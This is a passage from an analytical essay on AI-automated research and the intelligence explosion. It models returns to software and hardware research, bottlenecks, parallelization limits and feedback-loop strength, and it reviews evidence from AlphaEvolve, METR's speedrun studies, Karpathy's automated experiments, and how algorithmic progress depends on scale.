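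This assumption matters more when automation is uneven. If AI does equal shares of software and hardware research, cutting every link between the two raises the threshold only from 17 to 20 percent, because the hardware loop is strong enough to cause explosive growth by itself. If AI instead does 60 percent of software research and 10 percent of hardware research, the sum is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and growth explodes. Without transfer, each loop is below 1 and fades. Losing half of each software gain on its way to chip research is enough to lower the spectral radius to about 0.94, which is also below 1. The uneven case is more relevant because automation has so far gone much further in software than in chips.

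### How fast chip research gets harder

The coefficient of 5 on hardware lowers the thresholds more than any other number. It goes back to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which compares the growth of various technologies with the research effort behind them. For chips, the paper uses Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35 percent a year. To measure effort, it adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of manufacturing equipment and divides the total by the wage of skilled workers.

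Effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed about the same. Each unit of research effort therefore produced about 7 percent less growth each year than the year before. Dividing this 7 percent by the 35 percent growth in transistor counts gives βH = 0.2. Diminishing returns were this mild despite the steep fall in research productivity because chips improved so much that each doubling added only a little difficulty. In the economy as a whole, productivity grew by only about 1.5 percent a year while research productivity fell by about 5 percent, giving a β of 3.4. Davidson and colleagues use 3.1, which comes from the journal version by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020).

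The hardware estimate depends on which research is counted. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, they found that effort rose only eightfold. The same division gives a β of about 0.14, which lowers the threshold for hardware alone from 20 to about 14 percent. A broader measure, in which effort rose 26-fold, raises that threshold to about 22 percent. Intel's semiconductor research grew 347-fold, which would imply a threshold near 39 percent, but Intel was very small in 1971 and does not represent the industry well.

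The fraction fH has to refer to all the research behind Moore's law, and chip design is only part of it. Much of the rest went into materials, manufacturing processes and machines, where AI cannot do the work without physical experiments. Suppose that AI does 40 percent of the tasks in chip design and that design accounts for a quarter of the relevant research. Then fH is 10 percent and adds 0.5 to the sum in the condition. Using 40 percent instead would add 2, which would suggest that growth was far past the threshold.

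Past transfer may also have made βH look smaller than it is. Bloom and colleagues note that an advance in another field, such as materials science, could have helped chip research. They reasonably say that this does not threaten their finding that research productivity fell, because such help would have raised it. But it matters when the estimate is used in a model without direct spillovers. If outside advances had contributed as much to chip progress as the growth in chip research did, βH would be about 0.4 and the coefficient would be 2.5. Anyone who forecasts with a coefficient of 5 implicitly assumes that outside help will keep pace with chip research.

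Finally, transistor counts are not quite the quantity in the model, which needs computing performance per dollar for AI work.

### How fast software research gets harder

Estimates for software are lower and less consistent. The latest, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), divides the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. The paper estimates that efficiency grew by 0.92 a year in logarithmic units, based mainly on how quickly the compute needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen. Staff grew by about 0.86 a year in the same units, so the ratio is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

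Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates. Erdil and colleagues studied the chess program Stockfish, while Davidson and Houlden used data on computer vision, the source of the figure of 1.2 that Forethought cites. Ho and Whitfill made separate estimates for computer vision and language models. If each central estimate is used as the coefficient on fS, it implies a different threshold for software alone:

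| Area measured | Returns to research | Range | Share of software research AI must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Growth does not explode even at 100% |
| AI efficiency, mainly at inference | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 93% |
| Computer vision, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 83% |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 79% |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 53% |

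Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Like Ho and Whitfill, Erdil and colleagues warn that such estimates can miss spillovers from other fields, and they add that the estimates can also miss growth in experimental compute. In their chess data, for example, Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers introduced methods based on neural networks. Someone who counted only the people working on chess programs would credit them with the whole jump, although much of the work on neural networks had taken place elsewhere.

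Erdil and colleagues also find that in many cases no measure of research effort explains progress significantly better than a model in which effort has no effect. Research obviously does have an effect, so the data series are probably too short or too noisy to show it. A coefficient of 1 for software is a reasonable central value, but the evidence is also compatible with 0.5 or 2.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

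The low thresholds also depend on the assumption that 1 percent more AI labour always raises research effort by the same percentage, however much AI labour there already is. Research effort can then grow without limit as AI labour increases. If AI does 20 percent of the tasks, a thousandfold increase in AI labour multiplies research effort by 1000^0.2, or about 4, and a millionfold increase multiplies it by about 16.

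Tasks in a research project often complement one another, though, which creates bottlenecks of the kind that Amdahl's law describes. Tadepalli models this with an elasticity of substitution σ, which describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is zero if every task is indispensable in fixed proportion. When σ is below 1, research effort can never exceed

*L* × (1 − *f*)^(−1/(1−σ)),

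where *L* is the human research labour available and *f* is the share of tasks AI can do. In Tadepalli's baseline, σ is 0.61. If AI can do 20 percent of the tasks, even an unlimited supply of AI labour then raises research effort by only about 77 percent. At 13 percent, the threshold for all sectors, it raises effort by only about 43 percent. Gains of that size cannot sustain an explosion, so a fixed and modest level of automation would not be enough.

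Davidson and colleagues argue that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation advances fast enough, because the ceiling rises as AI takes over more tasks. Under Tadepalli's formula, the ceiling at 90 percent automation is more than 300 times the human effort. This answers the objection in principle, but it changes what the thresholds mean. If tasks are complements, passing 13 or 20 percent automation does not start an explosion, and the outcome depends on how quickly automation continues.

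Tadepalli tries to measure that speed for software. His model has two conditions, and both must hold. Efficiency has to improve fast enough to keep expanding the supply of AI labour, and the share of tasks that only people can do has to shrink fast enough to keep raising the ceiling. Each condition requires a return above 1, and the return for efficiency is the 1.07 already described.

Tadepalli uses time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, to estimate the share of tasks AI can do. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to better software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The resulting return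 is 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, though he declines to call that share a probability. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of them. That ranking is less certain than the 80 percent figure suggests, because METR chose its tasks to test models rather than sampling them from an AI company's work. If real research contains more very long tasks than the test suite does, automation will proceed more slowly than he estimates.

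His calculation also holds the stock of chips fixed, because he considers chips unlikely to be part of the loop over short periods. It therefore leaves out the hardware link, which has the largest coefficient in Davidson and colleagues' condition. It also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments.

### The time each turn takes

The equations so far assume that every gain feeds back immediately. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this assumption makes singularities much too easy to reach. A real loop improves AI in steps. If the time each step takes, called the generation time, never falls below a fixed minimum, only a finite number of steps fit into any finite period. Each step adds a finite amount, so the loop cannot reach a singularity, however large the steps become.

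A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many steps to fit into a finite period. If successive steps take one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they all finish within two years. If they take one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit. The size of the gains matters little, because adding the same amount at every step produces a singularity in the first case and no rate of growth produces one in the second.

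Ord illustrates the first case with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AI does the research behind Moore's law, and each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, so the singularity comes after four years. Faster chips speed up the researchers who design the next chips, and this kind of feedback is what makes hardware so important in Davidson and colleagues' model. But real manufacturers have to build and install equipment for each new generation of chips, which takes some time however fast the researchers think.

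Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. If they reach a minimum and each generation still improves AI by the same proportion, growth settles into a fast exponential. An AI that improved by 10 percent every month, for example, would keep improving about threefold every year. That could still be dangerously fast. But with such a minimum, the 16, nine and six years in Davidson and colleagues' simulations indicate when their equations break down, and are a weaker guide to what AI would be like by then.

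The coefficients in the condition measure how strong each loop is, not how long it takes. Hardware has the largest coefficient but a much longer cycle than software, so a model with explicit delays could satisfy the same condition and still depend mainly on software for several years.

Ord also doubts that measurements of returns can settle whether growth will explode. A singularity depends on returns at every level of AI capability, but researchers can only measure them over the range AI has covered so far, so he treats a return above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion. Growth of 10, 20 and then 30 percent in successive months would be faster than exponential, but it would never produce a singularity if the pattern continued. The hardware figure of 0.2 is open to the same doubt, because Davidson and colleagues apply an average from 1971 to 2014 to progress far beyond that range.

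Ord gives one reason to think the model understates what might happen. The model describes AI systems that become cheaper to run, and hence more numerous, without becoming more intelligent. He calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research on making itself more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

### How many researchers can work at once

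A growing population of AI researchers also needs enough useful work that can be done in parallel. In the usual equation, λ accounts for some duplicated work, but enough researchers can still make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) rejects this assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to test one change before designing the next.

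Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, therefore limits effective research effort to the research labour and equipment available or the amount that current tools for dividing and coordinating work can put to good use, whichever is smaller. He calls these tools parallelization technology. An example is software that lets teams of AI agents split up a project. He distinguishes three cases by how quickly the technology improves.

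Suppose β is 0.5 and research labour grows in proportion to the technology. If all of that labour can be used, each doubling of the technology raises the growth rate by about 41 percent. If the limit on useful effort rises only in proportion to the technology to the power 0.7, growth still explodes, but each doubling raises the growth rate by about 15 percent. If the power is 0.5, the growth rate stays constant and there is no explosion. The returns to research are 2 in all three cases, so they alone do not determine whether growth explodes.

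Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so historical data are of little help with the other limit, which would become important only after automation had made researchers abundant. He expects a large one-time improvement when AI replaces people, since copies of a model can share code, results and context without years of training. He also notes that automation could speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of researchers, for example if AI systems develop better judgement about which experiments to run. Nobody has yet measured how quickly the limit rises. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and observing when additional agents stop helping.

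His argument also implies that cheaper chips and faster chips help software research differently. More chips, or cheaper ones, let researchers run more experiments side by side. But some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and only technological advances such as faster chips can shorten that part of the run. Davidson and colleagues' model measures hardware by performance per dollar, so it treats both kinds of improvement alike. If software research runs into Trammell's limit, one chip that is twice as fast would help it more than two chips at half the price each.

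### Reproduction numbers and links between companies

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts several of these factors into one number, by analogy with the reproduction number of an epidemic:

*R* = χ*a*/σ.

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that effect that survives testing, review and integration into the next system, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. A small extra gain leads to larger gains in later development cycles if *R* is above 1, and its effect fades if *R* is below 1. For example, with *a* = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, *R* is 0.75. If removing a bottleneck in human review then raised χ to 0.8, *R* would be 1.2, even though the model itself had become no better at research.

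More staff or compute makes progress faster in Burtsev's basic model but leaves *R* unchanged. The pace of progress therefore doesn't prove whether AI is amplifying its own improvement. Even when *R* is above 1, an extra gain cannot grow faster than ln *R* divided by the delay before gains return, however much research a company does. If *R* is 1.5 and gains return after six months, they double about every ten months at best. If they return after two years, as they might through new chips, doubling takes more than three years.

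Burtsev applies the spectral-radius condition to companies instead of research fields. If two companies each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, neither can sustain acceleration alone. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's advances, through publications, shared tools or staff who change jobs, the spectral radius is 1.1 and the two accelerate together. This expresses mathematically Hanson's point that gains leak between competitors. In Burtsev's simulation of an open research community, three such groups advance from human-level AI to far more capable systems in about 2.8 years, versus 6.1 years for laboratories that share little. He chose the strengths of the links to illustrate the mechanism, and existing data are not enough to estimate *a*, χ and σ separately, even for a single company.

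## From one part of the training software to another

When AI improves AI software, it often improves a single component, such as a kernel or a training schedule. The overall speedup depends on that component's share of the total training time and on whether AI can also improve the other components.

### When AI improves only one component

Cunningham and colleagues model a training process that needs two sub-algorithms with efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂. Their compute costs are 1/*A*₁ and 1/*A*₂, which add up to the cost of the whole:

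1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

Suppose AI can improve only the second part, and both efficiencies start at 2. Each part then uses half a unit of compute, so *A* is 1. If AI makes the second part ten times as efficient, that part uses only 0.05 units and *A* rises to 1.82. Another tenfold improvement raises *A* only to 1.98. No improvement in the second part can raise *A* above 2, because the first part still uses half a unit.

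The elasticity of *A* with respect to *A*₂ equals the second part's share of the total cost, *A*₁/(*A*₁ + *A*₂). In this example it starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.09 after the first tenfold improvement. From then on, a 1 percent gain in the second part makes the whole less than 0.1 percent more efficient.

This falling share can end an acceleration. Gains in the second part lead to more capable models, which improve that part further, but less and less of each gain reaches the whole. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Suppose a training run takes 100 hours, 90 of them in a part that AI can improve. AI makes that part two times faster in the first year, a further three times faster in the second, then four times in the third and five times in the fourth. The whole run shrinks to 55 hours, then 25, then about 14 and 11. Its yearly speed-up is 1.8-fold, 2.2-fold, 1.8-fold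 and 1.3-fold. The first two years alone would suggest that progress is accelerating, but it then slows even though AI is still getting better at its part of the work. Progress picks up again only if AI also starts to improve the other part.

A component can also run out of room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that already runs at 50 percent efficiency and so can at most double in speed. If that kernel took half the training time, doubling its speed would shorten training by a quarter. Other algorithms have improved by factors of hundreds or more and may have much further to go.

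The equation assumes that training always needs the same amount of work from both parts. Developers can partly avoid this constraint by making more use of whichever part has become faster. If the calculations for long texts become faster, for example, they can train on longer texts and get a better model in the same time.

### How AlphaEvolve works

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve computer programs. It is a useful test case because Google applied it to several layers of its AI infrastructure and published some of the results as percentages. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail.

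The user supplies a working program, marks the sections that the system may change, and writes an evaluator, which runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats a short cycle:

1. It picks an earlier program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
2. A Gemini model, one of Google's language models, proposes changes to particular lines.
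3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The new program goes into the database, where later prompts can draw on it.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, so the search doesn't spend all its time refining one idea. Quick tests eliminate most bad candidates, and a promising one can then receive around 100 compute-hours of testing. In the 2025 version, the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many proposals quickly, while the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer but better ones.

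FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system, could change only a single function of 10 to 20 lines. It needed millions of proposals and gained nothing from larger language models. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of proposals, and works better with stronger models. When Novikov and colleagues restricted it to a small model on a matrix-multiplication problem, its results got worse. A better Gemini model can therefore find better improvements to the software that trains the next one.

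### What AlphaEvolve improved

AlphaEvolve's first application was to Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity, which goes to waste. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the available machines for each job. The team developed it in a simulator, tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and deployed it across all of Google's data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. Only some of the recovered capacity goes to AI research, since the same data centres also serve Google's other products.

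The second was a matrix-multiplication kernel for training Gemini. Such a kernel splits a large multiplication into blocks, and the best block sizes depend on the shapes of the matrices and on the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing the block sizes, using running times on real TPUs, Google's AI chips. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, used half the shapes in the search and kept the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the rule written by experts, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 percent.

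We can estimate from these two figures how much of the training time the kernel took. At 1.23 times its old speed, the kernel needs about 18.7 percent less time. If that saved 1 percent of the whole run, the kernel must have taken about 5.3 percent of it. If "23 percent faster" instead means that the kernel's running time fell by 23 percent, the share was 4.3 percent. Either way, even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened training by only about 5 percent. Because the published 1 percent is rounded, the true share could be from about 2 to 8 percent.

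AlphaEvolve also worked on FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the Transformer's attention mechanism, which determines how much each piece of text influences the others. It made the kernel 32 percent faster and the code around it 15 percent faster for a model that Google runs at large scale on graphics processors. The team compared the changed code with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the changed code was correct for every possible input. These changes speed up inference, but the overall speedup can't be calculated without knowing the kernel's share of the running time.

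AlphaEvolve rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix-multiplication unit to remove unnecessary bits. The chip's designers checked the change, and Google included it in an upcoming TPU. But the design tools that Google uses later in the process independently found the same saving, so the chip would probably have had it anyway. The result shows that one system can work on both software and chips, but it is weak evidence that better AI software sped up chip development.

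Outside Google's infrastructure, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution about 75 percent of the time and beat it about 20 percent of the time. Each application was a separate search with its own evaluator. The searches used the same method and Gemini models, but findings about kernels or circuits were not carried over to other searches.

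Some transfer occurred within individual searches. Even when Novikov and colleagues cared about only one score, asking AlphaEvolve to improve several often gave a better result on that one. They suggest that programs that do well on different scores have different structures, and that showing the language model this variety leads to more varied proposals.

Google's measured savings were small compared with the normal pace of progress. If Gemini's developers got 0.7 percent more compute from better scheduling and needed 1 percent less time for training, they could do about 1.7 percent more training. Algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year, so normal progress produces a gain of this size in less than six days. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that each turn of the feedback loop takes months.

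The larger effect may have been on the engineers' time. According to Novikov and colleagues, optimising the kernel used to take several months of engineering and now takes days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it used to take weeks. Engineers could spend the saved time on parts of training that AI can't yet improve, which would be transfer through labour. The 1 percent figure does not include any such benefit, and Google has not published a measurement of it.

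### Google's reports since 2025

Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced in December that selected Google Cloud customers could use AlphaEvolve, and Google opened it to all its cloud customers in July 2026. By then the company was using it much more widely itself. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a May update, the system had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, said it had proposed an efficient but counterintuitive circuit, which Google built into the chip. This seems to be a stronger result than the 2025 rewrite, although Google did not say how much faster or more efficient the chip became.

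The update also reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in a cache, a small, fast memory. Similar work had previously taken people months. AlphaEvolve also cut the extra data written to storage in Google's Spanner database by 20 percent and suggested compiler techniques that made software take up nearly 9 percent less storage. These are savings in general infrastructure, and they help AI research only to the extent that they free machines or engineers for it.

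Some customers achieved much larger gains in training. According to the update, Schrödinger, a company that simulates molecules for drug discovery, made its models of atomic forces about four times as fast both to train and to run. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models and also improved the model's quality. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes Klarna's engineers as saying that the system tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and made deep changes to the architecture. Klarna's gain is far larger than the 1 percent for Gemini, partly because AlphaEvolve could change much more of the training pipeline. Experts had probably also worked far more on Gemini's training code beforehand, leaving less to improve. Klarna's result comes from Google's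 own marketing, and it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Outside Google, too, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory connected AlphaEvolve to the Frontier supercomputer so that it could write kernels, compile them and test them on the machine's AMD chips. They checked each kernel's speed and numerical accuracy. In published comments, they called this an encouraging first step but gave no figure for any speed-up.

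### Where AI can check its own work

All of these applications had an evaluator that could score a program without human judgement. Kernels are especially suitable because they are quick to check. METR (2026) expects checks to be cheap for some work on post-training, inference and elicitation (getting better performance from a finished model, for example through prompts and tools). A full-scale test of a pre-training method can cost millions of dollars, so researchers usually start with small models, although the gains may not hold for larger ones.

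An improvement that is easy to check may still have little overall effect. The Gemini kernel was easy to test but took only about 5 percent of training time. AI may have more room to improve post-training, because some post-training experiments need little compute and the methods have no obvious limit comparable to a chip's maximum speed.

AI agents have helped improve several parts of the training software in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. In April, METR (2026) found that four of the 77 records were credited to an AI agent alongside a human. Two involved kernels, one changed the connections between layers and the way the chips share work, and one adjusted the training schedule. One agent also discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. METR judged all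 four contributions shallow or moderately deep, but so were many recent human ones, and four records are too few to show a difference between agents and humans.

In July, METR measured how far agents could get on the same problem without human help. It gave them the code for the 78th record, which trained the model in about 86 seconds, and spent more than $10,000 on the runs. It then estimated each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. METR estimated that people needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent improvement, so even the best agents fell behind human researchers after a gain of little more than 1 percent.

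OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress during their runs, but their gains disappeared when METR tested the final programs again. Training times vary randomly, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps the fastest will sometimes keep one that was fast by chance. Even an automatic check can therefore mislead unless it is repeated enough times.

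The Decoder, a technology news site, compares these horizons with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the speedrun. It also notes that METR did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The measurement is therefore a lower bound on what current agents can do. METR also did not test people and agents working together, who might do better than either alone.

### Post-training and data

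Much less is known about AI's contribution to post-training and data work. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally do better on AI optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours per problem, but often fail at complex debugging. Real data work involves both optimisation and debugging. An agent might adjust the mix of training examples very well and still fail to notice that some of them are wrong.

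Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering pre-training data to bring a largely one-time gain. They see more room for improvement in post-training, where companies can keep producing new examples and new environments, meaning simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives rewards. AI could help build these environments, and a better model could then build better ones. This loop is plausible, but they do not estimate its strength.

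Google DeepMind lists synthetic data and building blocks for neural networks among AlphaEvolve's uses in 2026, but gives no figures for either. In a small commercial example, AlphaEvolve reduced the error of sales forecasts at Coolblue, an online retailer, by more than 5 percent in about 200 rounds. It did this by changing how the forecasting program prepared the data and which models it combined. This shows that a single search can improve both data preparation and model choice, at least for a forecasting program that is quick to test.

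Novikov and colleagues also suggest using AlphaEvolve's results to train the next language model. Gemini would then learn to produce directly the kind of solution that AlphaEvolve now finds only after a long search, which would probably improve the next version of AlphaEvolve too. This was still a proposal in 2025, but it would transfer gains from kernels and algorithms to post-training.

### Whether gains add, multiply or interfere

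Time savings in separate parts of the same training calculation add up. If one kernel saves 3 minutes of a 100-minute run and another saves 2, together they save 5. Gains multiply when they affect different factors of the training time, which is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. If a better optimiser (the method that adjusts the weights) needs 10 percent fewer steps and a better kernel makes each step 10 percent shorter, the run takes 81 percent of its original time.

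Large improvements to several parts can have a much greater effect together than their separate effects suggest. In the model with two equal parts, a tenfold improvement in either part alone makes the whole only 1.82 times as efficient. Improving both makes it ten times as efficient, while multiplying the separate effects would predict only 3.3 times, because each improvement removes the bottleneck that limited the other. Tests of one part at a time could therefore greatly underestimate the effect of an AI that is good at improving all of them.

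Gains can also interfere with each other. Two changes may remove the same waste, or one may undo the conditions that made the other useful. For example, a new architecture can change the shapes of the matrices and slow down a kernel tuned for the old ones. Google checked for part of this problem by testing AlphaEvolve's rule on shapes that the search had not used.

To measure such effects for two changes, researchers need four versions of the program: the original, one with each change, and one with both. Suppose the original takes 100 minutes and each change alone reduces this to 90. If both together reduce it to 81, the gains multiply. If the time stays at 90, the gains overlap completely, and if it falls below 81, the changes reinforce each other. Testing every combination of 20 changes would take more than a million versions, so researchers usually test all the changes together and perhaps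 remove one at a time.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran an experiment of the combined kind in March 2026. He let an agent spend two days trying to improve the training of a small language model (Fortune, 2026). The agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 useful changes, which Karpathy then applied together to a larger model. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* (Schmid) lists settings for the optimiser, the initial weights and the attention mechanism among the changes. Together, the changes shortened training from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, about 11 percent.

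The average speed-up was about 0.6 percent per change. The result shows that many small gains from different parts of the training code can persist when combined, at least in models of this size. It doesn't show that the gains were independent, because the agent kept a change only if it improved the model, which would have removed many changes that conflicted with earlier ones.

Karpathy then told the agent to look for ideas in a project based on the NanoGPT speedrun. He wrote on Hacker News (2026) that this second round reduced the time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. Some of the gain came from new architecture code, including an extra connection between layers. This is a direct example of transfer by reuse, although a person had to tell the agent where to look.

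The speedrun is the longest public record of combined gains. METR's April analysis covers 36 contributors who reduced the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026, a 31-fold speed-up. That averages 4 to 5 percent per record. Shallow and moderately deep ideas together account for a factor of about 21. Modest improvements of the kind that AI agents now find can therefore produce a large speed-up when many are combined.

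Contributors set the early records mostly by changing the architecture, later ones by improving attention and the division of work between chips, and the most recent ones more often by improving optimisers and kernels. The two-part model would predict this shift, because each large gain makes the remaining parts more important. But new software libraries and new contributors could also have caused it.

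Researchers cannot tell from the 31-fold total whether the gains were independent. Each record improved on the one before, so multiplying the successive speed-ups gives the total by definition, even if some ideas worked only because of earlier ones. To find out, researchers would have to add each later change separately to the 2024 program, or remove the changes one by one from the latest version. METR calls it "an open question" how faster pre-training research combines with progress in the rest of AI development.

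Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time. On the matrix-multiplication problem, the search did worse without its database of earlier programs, background information in the prompts, the larger language model, or automatic improvement of the prompts. It also did worse when it could change only one part of the program. So each part helped when the others were present. But these tests covered a research tool on a mathematical task, and no comparable test covers kernels, optimisers, data and post-training together.

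How much gains overlap may also depend on who finds them. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that can pick only the apples within its reach. If this model is right, a second agent of the same kind finds little after the first has finished, whereas earlier human work leaves the agent's advantage over people unchanged. Gains from similar agents would then overlap much more than gains from agents and people. METR's results fit the first of these claims, since the agents' progress flattened as spending rose, but METR has not tested whether a different model could continue where one agent had stopped.

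## From small experiments to large pre-training runs

Autoresearch, Karpathy's tool for automated experiments, limits each training run to five minutes, so an agent can test about 12 changes an hour, as adlrocha explains in *Auto-research*. A company pre-trains a new leading model only every few months, and each of those runs uses far more compute. Automated small experiments therefore speed up frontier AI only to the extent that their findings hold in the large runs.

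### How algorithmic progress depends on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which discoveries had reduced the compute needed to train language models. They started from an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues, who had inferred from published results for hundreds of models that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues instead trained small models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

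Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient, but multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7. The gains overlapped, so tests of single changes overstated the total. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for better data, better tokenizers (which cut text into the units a model reads) and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each piece of text. That brought the total to about 76, which is about 1/290 of 22,000.

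They argue that most of the missing gains appear only at larger scale. To test this, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, from 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and compared how quickly the loss fell as compute grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

The gap widens because the two designs follow power laws with different exponents. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as *C*^(−α) for the old design and as *C*^(−α′) for the new one, where *C* is training compute. The factor by which the new design saves compute is then proportional to

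*C*^(1 − α/α′).

If α is two thirds of α′, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the saving ten times as large. If the exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale.

For many improvements, the exponents were nearly equal. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer without four kinds of changes introduced since 2017, and its loss fell with compute at almost the same rate as a modern Transformer's. Switching between two common optimisers, SGD and Adam, also changed efficiency by a roughly constant factor. A small experiment can measure gains of this kind fairly well, at least within the range of sizes the study covered.

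Conclusions drawn from small experiments can also be wrong for large runs. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used relatively small runs to work out how a developer should divide extra compute between a larger model and more data, and they favoured larger models. In 2022, a Google DeepMind team found that model and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. The two recipes are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but Chinchilla scaling is more efficient at larger sizes. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a developer who still followed the 2020 recipe at 2023 budgets would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one who used Chinchilla scaling, though they don't know how many developers did so.

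When Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the early Transformer is 352 times as efficient as the LSTM. Chinchilla scaling contributes another factor of 3.7, and the gains that don't depend on scale contribute 2.6, for a total improvement of about 3,360-fold. Counted in doublings, 88 percent of this progress came from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, the two changes that depend on scale. A developer who never trained with more than 10^16 operations would have seen efficiency rise only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law gives over ten years.

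Cunningham and colleagues quote yearly rates from this work of 1.5 times at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. The small-scale rate is consistent with the 76-fold total over 11 years, which is about 1.5 times a year. The current version of the paper gives a lower frontier rate of about 2.1. Over 11 years, a rate of 1.5 compounds to an 86-fold gain, 2.1 to about 3,500-fold and 2.5 to about 24,000-fold.

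Much of the frontier rate may be due more to spending than to discovery, since the compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers whose efficiency grows 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

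The figure of 3,360 is extrapolated from small experiments, so I trust the direction of the result more than its size. The fitted data begin at 10^16 operations, about a millionth of the 2023 budget. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have hardly studied how to scale LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25 percent in each direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gains.

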